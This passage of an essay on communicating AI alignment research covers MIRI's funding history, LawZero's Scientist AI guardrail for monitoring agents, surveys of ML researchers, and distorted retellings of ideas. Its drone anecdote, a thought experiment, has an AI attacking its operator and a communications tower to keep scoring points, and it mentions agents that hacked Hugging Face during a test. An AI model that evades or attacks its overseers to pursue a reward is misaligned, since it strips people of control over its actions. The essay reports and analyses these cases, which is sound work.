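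### Poor explanation or real disagreement?

Some of the dispute did come from poor explanation. Karnofsky had assumed that the institute was preparing a theory for one kind of AI, an agent with carefully chosen goals. Muehlhauser explained that it wanted to train specialists who could judge any design, including tools. This cleared up the misunderstanding, but Karnofsky then objected that a broad mission gives donors less to check an organisation against, so the organisation has to be more impressive overall.

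The disagreement about tools continued after both replies, so better writing probably wouldn't have ended it. Part of it was about whether people can follow what complicated software is doing. Yudkowsky mentioned the winner of a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's recommendations, an entry that blended 107 algorithms and would be hard for anyone to interpret. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film. Neither offered evidence from the makers.

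They also disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser thought it was enough that the risk was enormous and the institute compared well with others working on it. Karnofsky compared the institute with every charity that asks for money, a comparison that no summary of alignment could have settled.

To answer a few of the complaints, the institute had to improve its bookkeeping rather than argue. One reader said a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity that hadn't had an outside audit. Muehlhauser said the institute was hiring a bookkeeper and offered to let people earmark donations for an audit.

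Another comment asked whether detailed explanations help raise money. Supporters may give out of general goodwill, and each added claim gives them something else to disagree with, so a newsletter that repeats the same few points might work better. Someone replied that the institute also wanted to make people more rational, and could hardly do that while relying on donors not to think too hard. The worry may be justified for small donations, but a large funder will investigate anyway, so it is better to have the answers already written.

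Both sides were partly right about tools. Chatbots that only answered questions came before capable agents, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then turned the same kind of model into agents because customers wanted work done, which supports Muehlhauser's point about incentives.

The institute didn't need to win this argument to get its cause funded. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) still lists the possibility that advanced non-agents will come first as a reason for uncertainty, and calls the main argument about losing control "difficult to briefly summarize and highly speculative". But it concludes that the risks are plausible and worth preparing for given the stakes.

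### The 2016 assessment of MIRI

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which made an unusually thorough attempt to judge MIRI's research. MIRI picked five of its best recent papers and results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, reviewed the written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its program officers, spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

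Open Philanthropy compared the research's total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

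A well-written paper can still fail to convince a donor's adviser that the research is promising. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert called one paper, about computer systems that can check proofs about systems like themselves, "exceptionally well-written". The expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers was also impressed, but noticed that the paper barely discussed its connection to AI safety. The adviser found it less promising than most safety research, mainly because the adviser thought the problem it addressed would probably never arise. One reason was that people might build tool AIs that weren't agents.

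When the old objection about tools and agents came up again, Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that the distinction made little difference to whether the research was useful. If the distinction seemed important, he suspected a miscommunication, and he planned to write more about it. Muehlhauser had promised clearer writing on the same subject four years earlier.

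Soares thought most of the wider disagreement came from two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was harder to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to influence which kind of AI people build first. One page defending those beliefs would probably have helped a donor more than a better summary of the theorems.

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and accepted that its exposition might be weak. But it argued that two of the papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction, which it hadn't yet published. It had also predicted that the outside reviewers wouldn't be impressed, with Soares giving one paper an 8% chance of seeming good to them and another 20%.

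MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If it was right, the reviews were weak evidence of the work's quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers would be unimpressed by 90% of good work and 97% of bad work. A donor who thought there was a 50% chance that the work was good should then lower that only to about 48%. But a worthless research programme could be defended in exactly the same way, and the donor would have little evidence except MIRI's own opinion.

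Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, and thought a case could be made for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million. Its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy's own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when hardly anyone else did, and was likely to bring more researchers into the field. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

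In the assessment, Open Philanthropy also criticised how MIRI explained itself to other experts. It believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It would reassess MIRI after two years, and would then probably want to see either a stronger case that was easier to evaluate or other good results.

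### Why the funding grew

Open Philanthropy increased its support much sooner than it had expected.

| Year | Grant | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Possible value despite strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | A supplement to the 2017 grant |
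| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | The combined judgement of a committee |

Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI became more favourable in 2017, largely because of one reader. This machine-learning researcher, who had an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety, was very positive about logical induction (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. One critic lost a $1,000 bet that the next assessment wouldn't be more favourable.

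Other donors can examine that reason by reading the result and asking another expert. The reason for the size of the 2020 grant is much harder to examine, because Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before and set the amount by aggregating a committee's judgements. Together with an earlier grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for those two years. Eight months after that announcement, Soares admitted that the research push had largely failed. This shows that other donors can learn little from a rising grant about whether the work is succeeding. It doesn't prove the 2016 reviewers right, because much of the push was newer than the papers they had read.

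### MIRI's own appeals

MIRI started a public fundraiser ten days after announcing the 2016 grant. The goal was $750,000, and 251 donors gave $589,248. In the appeal, MIRI told readers about the critical assessment and explained where it disagreed.

It also gave donors a dated goal and a statement of how much money would be enough, which they rarely get. Soares hoped to have a mathematical theory by 2020 of an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world it reasons about. He called this "very ambitious", and MIRI didn't manage it, but outsiders could at least see that it hadn't. Donations beyond $1.25 million would make little difference to the next year's plans. MIRI (2017) later reviewed the year's work against its earlier goals and predictions.

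Explaining its work better may have helped MIRI attract a donation. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explains why he was giving to MIRI for the first time, although his opinion of its approach had hardly changed. One of his reasons was that MIRI had begun to put more emphasis on explaining its work well.

MIRI also argued against funding only work whose benefits are easy to show. Universities and companies already support research that suits their methods, so Soares expected a nonprofit to add more by choosing questions those methods don't suit. He hoped some deep problems were badly suited to the usual ways of thinking rather than especially hard. In the discussion under the 2016 appeal, a colleague added that there was no point in leaving academia only to recreate its pressure to publish.

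Like the rocket dialogue, this argument supports strange research in general but gives no reason to choose MIRI's in particular. Open Philanthropy's approach in 2016 and 2017 seems like a sensible compromise. It made a modest grant at first, and a larger one once a qualified outsider was impressed.

MIRI's December 2025 fundraising appeal was its first in six years, and so its first since turning to communications and policy. A newcomer can more easily see how public pressure for a halt is supposed to help than how logical induction is supposed to. MIRI could point to its bestselling book, a draft international agreement and its chief executive's testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee.

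The appeal has no equivalent of the benchmark for 2020, so it is less clear than in 2016 what would count as failure. MIRI wrote that its goal was a world that understands the situation and responds adequately, not media coverage, and that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. A target such as a certain number of legislators publicly supporting a treaty by the end of 2027 would have given donors something to check.

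MIRI aimed to raise $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. It reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing the whole match. The match required an equal amount in donations, so the $1.8 million must exclude the matching funds, and the total was about $3.4 million. Donors gave about 41% of what MIRI had asked them for.

The shortfall doesn't show that the explanation failed. MIRI had warned that it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work. It also expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve, after spending about $7.1 million, and wanted donations mainly to raise that reserve to two years of spending. A donor could accept the whole case for a halt and still think a poorer organisation needed the money more.

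### Guides by third parties

Most donors can't commission academics to assess research, so some rely on people who compare organisations for them. A writer who goes by Larks published a long review of AI safety research and charities every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks compared what each organisation had produced during the year with its budget, then considered whether additional money would do more or less good than the average. Larks thought that judging organisations, rather than looking for good researchers wherever they worked, helped to keep the organisations accountable.

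This method depends on organisations publishing their research. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default. Larks had donated to MIRI for years but declined to that year because there was too little research to judge. MIRI may have had good reasons for secrecy, but it was asking donors to trust it when they could see the least of its work. Larks also encoded the final choice of charity with a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusion first.

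The method favours groups that publish a lot. A group that produces ten minor papers looks better relative to its budget than one that spends three years on a single important idea. Counting output also can't show whether any of the work would make a superintelligence safer.

Zvi Mowshowitz's recent round-ups of nonprofits cover more kinds of work, including policy and advocacy. He draws on his experience recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which matched donations to MIRI in 2025. His entries are much shorter than Larks's reviews, but they include how confident he is and a line on how the work is meant to help. That is probably more useful than a summary of the research to someone with an evening to spend. But relying on his entries means trusting one person's quick judgement of dozens of groups, which he warns readers not to do too readily.

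### LawZero and the return of the tool

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Bengio has told journalists that today's AI agents are like actors who imitate people and try to please them, whereas Scientist AI would be more like a psychologist who can understand and predict their behaviour.

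The technical paper he and other researchers had published that February describes a two-part system. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. People could use the system for scientific research or as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a chosen limit.

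The comparison with a psychologist is accurate, but it leaves out that someone has to define "harm" and choose the limit. A donor could also miss that the paper is a research plan, because "safe by design" can easily sound like it describes something that already works. The paper also says researchers will have to ensure that the AI lacks agency, because a prediction can help bring about what it predicts, as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient who died.

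In 2012 Karnofsky, a funder, proposed a tool that would search for the best action and display it, and researchers explained why it might not be safe. Scientist AI, which researchers proposed to funders, only estimates whether statements are true, so it avoids some of Yudkowsky's criticism of Karnofsky's tool. But someone could turn it into part of an agent by writing a short program that uses it to estimate how likely each of a thousand actions is to succeed and then carries out the most promising one. A LessWrong commenter who revisited Karnofsky's post after GPT-3 was released argued that agency is hard to keep out of any sufficiently capable system.

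The guardrail partly answers the problem of Muehlhauser's seventh team because it doesn't require everyone to stop building agents, but the seventh team would still have to install it. Bengio has also said that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies that spend vastly more, or persuade them to build the system themselves. A donor should probably worry about this more than about whether the AI has goals.

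LawZero could offer donors an early test that doesn't need a superintelligence. It could show a large record of agents' actions, some of them harmful, to Scientist AI and to an ordinary model that cost as much to train. Each could block at most 1% of the harmless actions. If Scientist AI didn't catch clearly more of the harmful ones, donors would have a good reason to stop paying for the new design. If it did, they would still have to decide how far a result with today's agents applies to much more capable ones.

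## Explaining alignment research to potential researchers

Unlike donors, who can wait for someone else to find out whether Scientist AI works, potential researchers have to decide whether to spend years finding out themselves. Most of them have other good options. Many people with the right skills already work in machine learning, and in 2022 two small projects asked some of them what they thought of the case for alignment research.

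### Which introductions they prefer

For the pilot study reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative they found it.

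| Overall place | Author | Subject | Stage of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Ways of thinking about future AI | 2 |
| 2= | Vael Gates (a talk) | What machine-learning researchers think of the arguments | 6 |
| 2= | Sam Bowman | Short overview | 1 |
| 4= | John Schulman | Common misconceptions | 7 |
| 4= | Stuart Russell | Short overview | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Research directions | 5 |
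| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How models could become dangerously misaligned | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | In-depth argument that advanced AI is a serious risk | 3 |

The participants preferred technical texts written by and for machine-learning researchers. They repeatedly complained that the other material was too philosophical, too speculative, too focused on existential risk or on fear, and offered too little empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noted that the three lowest-ranked introductions are popular among effective altruists and that they admire all three themselves. An alignment researcher who sends a colleague a personal favourite may therefore well choose badly.

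Participants agreed with Cotra's essay less than with Russell's article but found the two about equally informative, so a low rating for agreement doesn't mean that people learned little.

The ranking is also uncertain. Everyone went through the material in the same order, which took about three and a half hours, and the three lowest-rated introductions came consecutively in the middle. Tiredness can't fully explain their low ratings, because Gates's 45-minute talk came later and was rated well. But someone who disliked Carlsmith's argument may have had less patience with the next two. The gap at the top is also small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap at least that large would occur 29% of the time if there were no real difference.

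Participants could see who had written what. A commenter suspected that people call an argument "speculative" when it comes from a stranger and deep when it comes from someone they respect, and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be enough money or willing researchers to test it. Participants also probably knew that the person running the survey, who had not yet paid them, had given one of the talks.

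### A popular text that leaves out the argument

Steinhardt's posts compare an engineering approach to AI's future, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which starts from thought experiments about much more advanced systems. The posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI threatens humanity's existence, which is the claim machine-learning researchers are most likely to dispute. A researcher could therefore agree with everything in the posts without encountering that claim.

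Gates and Burns didn't ask whether a text had changed anyone's mind. When readers are asked only whether they like a text, agree with it and find it informative, a writer can raise its score by cutting whatever they object to. If the writer cuts the reason for doing the research, the text may attract people who then work on something with little bearing on superintelligence.

One commenter defended gentle introductions on the grounds that researchers who start thinking about a nearby topic on their own may be more open to the full argument a few months later, or even reinvent it. Another was alarmed because the technique works equally well for false conclusions. The first replied that opponents were welcome to use it too, since an argument is more likely to win on its merits when people have had time to consider it. That seems fair only if readers eventually come across what the introduction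 left out, and nobody checked whether they did.

Gates's talk suggests that explainers don't have to leave out existential risk. The whole talk is about alignment and existential risk, and participants still rated it almost as highly as Steinhardt's posts. Much of it reports how other researchers reacted to the arguments, so a sceptical viewer hears familiar objections from people in the same profession. It is only one talk, but it is probably a better model for other explainers than Steinhardt's posts.

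### What a conversation can do

The talk drew on Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates presented two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them.

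The researchers were split on both. Some expected normal AI development to solve alignment problems. Others thought that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that designers wouldn't give a system goals that led to it. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Many assumed that companies or governments were already dealing with the danger.

Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those figures are high for a single conversation, and they can't come only from enthusiasts, because 95% of the interviewees responded to the follow-up. But the project had no comparison group, the results were self-reported, and a "lasting effect" could include becoming more sceptical.

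This is probably partly because an interviewer can find out which step a listener is missing. Of 30 people who said at some point that AI would never reach roughly human-level generality, 9 eventually estimated when it might.

Changing someone's mind is easier than recruiting them. Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more or have a more specific research question or some incentive. The share is probably lower among the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Those who weren't interested mostly said it wasn't their problem, they weren't a good fit, or they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems.

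Gates and Burns recommend more short technical primers and more lists of problems that a researcher can start on immediately. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had offered such a list six years earlier. It is easier now than in 2022 to satisfy the people who wanted examples. An explainer can describe the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test, then offer a problem to work on.

### Do sceptics just not know the ideas?

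Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and concluded that unfamiliarity with the underlying concepts may explain some of the scepticism. If researchers reject the arguments because they have never met these concepts, clearer explanations should win many of them over.

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
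|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | 8% | 77% |

In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% of AI experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. But 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think AI experts know less about alignment than they actually do.

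People who knew the concepts were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. The largest correlation between familiarity with a concept and agreement with a belief was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in agreement (0.30² = 0.09). These figures don't really support Field's description of the overall relationship as strong.

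Familiarity may not be the cause, either. Worried people have more reason to read about alignment, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of the experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the idea predicts.

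Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant rated the same statements before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passage participants found most convincing was an extract from Russell's article, which Gates and Burns had also used.

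Gates's interviews don't fit Field's explanation very well. The researchers heard the arguments from someone who could answer questions, and they still disagreed with each other. Some sceptics lack the concepts, but many have understood the argument and think it's wrong. An explainer who treats this second group as beginners will probably lose their interest.

### Distillation

New alignment researchers have to catch up with a literature made up of academic papers and many blog posts. Distillation means rewriting existing research so that newcomers can learn it faster, without adding new results. Chris Olah and Shan Carter argue for it in *Research Debt* (2017), using the term for the work of explanation that a field has left undone. They compare a field to a mountain that each generation makes taller, so that the next has further to climb, even though somebody could have built a staircase.

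They also give a formula for the effort each researcher spends when everyone in a field tries to follow everyone else's work. It is roughly *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining one's own work, *b* is the effort of understanding one colleague's, and *N* is the number of colleagues. Suppose everyone spends 40 more hours on explanation, and this saves each reader one hour per colleague. Each person then saves a net 59 hours in a field of 100 people, but loses 21 in a field of 20. This may be one reason why early alignment researchers, whose field was small, neglected explanation, although the calculation leaves out newcomers, who benefit most.

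Olah and Carter think good distillation often transforms an idea rather than just polishing it, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So a field can't hand the work to people who only half understand the research. But those who could do it have had no career path, because their colleagues don't count it as a real contribution. Olah and others launched a journal, *Distill*, to give such work more standing. It went on hiatus in 2021, with a warning that the break might be indefinite.

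John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, took up the idea in *Call For Distillers*. He had recently published some mathematics about two months after roughly working it out, because explaining it took so long, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He describes two possible jobs:

- An independent distiller chooses published research, explains what it is for, invents new examples, and finds the intuitive story behind the argument.
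- An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or team and regularly writes up what they are thinking, which saves them time and may improve the research.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about alignment, is Wentworth's example of an independent distiller. Mark Xu, who helped develop the diamond-in-the-vault example, had worked as an adjunct for Christiano and another researcher. The skills Wentworth considers scarce are inventing examples while reading mathematics, extracting the core of an argument, and conveying it in words or drawings. A distiller also has to do most of the work of bridging the gap between researcher and reader. Adjuncts need to write quickly without being perfectionists.

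Distillation contests and training exercises followed, and some LessWrong readers found many of the results disappointing. Newcomers often write distillations to teach themselves, which is a sensible way to learn, but their first attempts rarely help others much. One critic argued that hardly anyone knows how to produce good explanations reliably, so encouragement and prize money would mostly produce mediocre ones. Wentworth broadly agreed and said his post hadn't addressed the main bottleneck.

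Even a clear distillation can give newcomers a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Alignment researchers often say that "reward is not the optimization target". They mean that rewarding a system during training strengthens whatever it was doing at the time, which doesn't necessarily make it want rewards. In 2022 an overview of the field repeated this claim as if it were settled, and a reader asked whether any rigorous work had established it. Someone offered a paper, a talk and a blog post, but conceded that in some sense nothing on the topic had been established yet. The reader wasn't satisfied. A newcomer who had learned only the phrase couldn't have followed this exchange or known that the claim was disputed.

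Trying to use an idea is a good way to expose gaps in understanding. People who entered the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, for instance, could find out fairly quickly whether they had understood the problem.

### Many research agendas at once

The overview that repeated the phrase was Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). It opens with a table of 24 organisations, researchers and projects that briefly describes the problem each one addresses, its approach and its size. Longer entries follow. The document took about 75 hours to produce.

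Larsen and Lifland warn that the researchers had not endorsed these descriptions of their work. They expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. People from several of the organisations did so, and Larsen and Lifland revised the entries. They label their opinions separately from their descriptions, and sometimes disagree with each other. Larsen also discloses that he wrote most of the post while training under Wentworth, whose research he views favourably.

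The table is less reliable as a map of the field. Larsen and Lifland left out most university groups because they didn't know that work well, and an academic researcher called this "a pretty glaring oversight". Another reader noticed that DeepMind's alignment staff of more than 20 had a slightly less detailed entry than a handful of people who had worked together for a few months. The length of an entry depended on how much the writers knew, as they say in their disclaimers, but a recruit could easily mistake length for importance.

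Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* covered fewer items in more depth. Shah started it in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley, and it had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. It gave a summary of each paper or post, followed by a separately labeled opinion. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah explains that people write papers about ideas they already consider important, so a view from a researcher who didn't do the work is helpful. The separate labels let a reader accept the summary and reject the opinion.

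Shah wrote for technical safety researchers and assumed that readers knew the jargon. But he estimated that only 100 to 200 of his first 889 subscribers could be researchers in the field. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found students, people at AI startups, and six researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk. He couldn't tell why most of those he didn't already know had subscribed. People considering a field may want to follow its research for a while before they read anything written for beginners.

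In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah said he was writing fewer summaries that only advertised a paper and more that explained its main insight. He was also choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He warned readers that the newsletter had become a weaker guide to the whole field and that they shouldn't treat it as an evaluation of anyone's work.

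Separate labels don't protect readers from a biased selection. Shah also worried that everyone in the field might come to believe something because it was in the newsletter, and then grow more confident because everyone else believed it too. He thought the risk was low because the newsletter covered too much for one idea to dominate. The risk is probably greater for newcomers, who have fewer other sources. Each issue took him about 15 hours. The last episode listed for the newsletter's podcast version dates from July 2022.

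Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in a yearly series and much broader than the first two. It organises about 800 links under dozens of research agendas, each with a summary of about a sentence. Its compilers say that they aren't specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They want to help new researchers learn their options, find the standard criticisms, and work out whom to ask for "actual information". They also list agendas that have gone inactive, which could help new researchers avoid applying to work on them.

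The website version has a "theory of change" field, which should tell a recruit how the work is supposed to help. The field does this well for *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), which is about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The stated plan is to look for better ways to supervise a more capable model, track whether those methods fail as capabilities increase, and use what researchers learn to keep stronger systems aligned.

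Two other entries give the same list of about a dozen assumptions, word for word, as their theory of change. The entry on *Inoculation prompting* (2025) is about deliberately prompting mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread into worse behaviour. The entry on *Inference-time: Steering* (2025) is about adjusting a finished model's internal activity without retraining it. The two methods may well rely on similar assumptions, but that field doesn't help someone choose between them.

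A commenter who had worked on research at the company AE Studio reported worse errors in another entry, which linked to three of the company's publications under titles that didn't exist. The entry also listed a critique that nobody seemed to have written, with a placeholder for a web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb Research said that its team had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. Readers who already know the work are the most likely to spot such errors, but they need the review least.

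### One project in a single row

Larsen and Lifland's table has a row for Truthful AI, a project by Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt. When Cotton-Barratt later clarified the project's purpose, Larsen and Lifland added his clarification to the longer entry but did not change the row.

| | In the row | In the longer entry, with the clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Deception" | Society's ability to solve hard problems, including alignment |
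| Work | "Create standards and datasets to evaluate model truthfulness" | Standards of truthfulness, institutions to enforce them, and AI systems that meet them |
| The hard part of alignment | Not mentioned | The project isn't trying to solve it |

Truthful AI covers "negligent falsehoods", which an AI can produce without any hidden motive, as well as deliberate lies. But the table lists its problem as "Deception", so a recruit who read only that row would probably expect a project about catching AIs that lie on purpose to hide dangerous plans. "Deception" does have that narrower meaning in the row for a project on overseeing AI reasoning, whose researchers want an AI to reason in ordinary language so that an overseer can look for deceptive thoughts.

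This misunderstanding could affect a career. Someone who wanted to study what goes on inside models might join the project and find that part of the work was designing institutions. Someone else might turn it down because it couldn't stop a scheming superintelligence, which its founders weren't trying to do. Larsen makes a similar objection, saying that solving alignment requires fixing the root cause of deception. He adds that he is confused about how the project would help society solve alignment, probably because he doesn't know much about it.

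An extra column stating what each project doesn't attempt would have prevented most of this. The entry for Truthful AI needs only 15 words: "Aims to help society solve problems such as alignment, not to align a superintelligence itself." Without such a column, recruits should contact the people doing the work before ruling a project out. Shah found that when he was lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always improved his opinion of it. That may be because authors are persuasive, but they also know what their project is for.

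## How short versions have distorted alignment ideas

Recruits can check a one-line description by writing to the people who do the work. Most readers of a short version never check it, so a mistake can survive for years and spread into other texts. Five kinds of error recur in the best-known cases:

- Lost status: people pass on a thought experiment as a test, or an ideal as a plan.
- Dropped condition: a claim that holds only in certain circumstances loses the part about the circumstances.
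- Example taken for the claim: people remember the illustration and argue with that.
- Misleading name: readers guess what an idea is from what its inventor called it.
- Copying without the source: someone summarises a summary, and keeps its mistakes.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's account of the talk, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. When the operator told it to spare a site, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. The trainers then took points off for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

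News outlets around the world repeated the story at the start of June. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it, though he thought the outcome was plausible even without a test.

The story is a good example in most respects. It includes the first fix people would think of and shows how that fix fails, much as Soares did with the broom's off switch. The only thing lost was that the scenario was hypothetical, and the journalists weren't mainly to blame for that. The society had quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", so editors had no "imagine" or "suppose" to cut. A reporter could have caught the mistake only by asking the Air Force.

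A thought experiment can show that a scoring rule gives a drone a reason to attack its operator, but not that a drone in training would discover this strategy, which is what made the story news. Anyone who heard the story and then the correction might reasonably suspect that people had made up the whole danger.

### What Coherent Extrapolated Volition proposed

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence should do if somebody had already solved the technical problem of giving it a goal. He objected to starting with a list of moral principles, as many people would, because the list would make its writers' mistakes permanent. His later article on the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the technical explanation website Arbital, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious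 deaths in battle.

His alternative, usually shortened to CEV, was to have the AI work out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. Extrapolating a volition takes this further, by predicting what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer maturing together.

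Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong with such a prediction. "Spread" means the AI can't tell what a person would end up wanting. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

"Coherent" refers to strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It isn't a majority vote, because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI should also need much more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. In an example from Arbital, nearly everybody would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should let them choose their own.

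The name "coherent extrapolated volition" undercuts this explanation because it sounds like a claim that humanity's wishes are coherent. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard read the proposal in roughly this way in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He expected that the predicted wishes would fail to converge, and concluded that the theory would probably have no real impact on the future. That treats agreement as all or nothing, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people agreed and keep their options open elsewhere. If the whole calculation was too chaotic, the AI was supposed to stop safely. Hibbard was right, though, that a safe stop wouldn't prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence with different goals.

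The essay also describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure for the AI to start from. Its purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Depending on people's extrapolated wishes, it might give way to a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. A summary that says CEV would govern the world forever presents one possible outcome as the proposal itself.

It is harder to say whether CEV was ever a plan. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he had a responsibility to describe his "current plans" in case he solved the harder problems, and he didn't suggest building some other superintelligence first. The later account on Arbital presents CEV as the ideal goal for an extremely advanced AI, to be attempted only by people very confident that they can align it. It recommends that the first such AI carry out limited tasks instead. The proposal's status therefore changed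 over the years, and someone who reads only one of the two texts will miss the change.

### One sentence and its copies

Yudkowsky began the essay by joking that its information, current as of May 2004, shouldn't become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. In an update, he wrote that it had actually taken two days, but that the text "isn't too far from the mark".

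The insight comes up again about ten pages later. He had realised that he was "conflating the two purposes" of CEV, as a starting procedure and as a Nice Place to Live, a world that people might want to stay in. "This essay is already obsolete!" he wrote. His rules, he explained, had made the AI look for something like a political compromise. He now thought that sufficiently strong agreement should be enough to rewrite the starting procedure completely, because otherwise humanity might get stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He left the passage in to show that he was still working on the problem, and said that for all he knew he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

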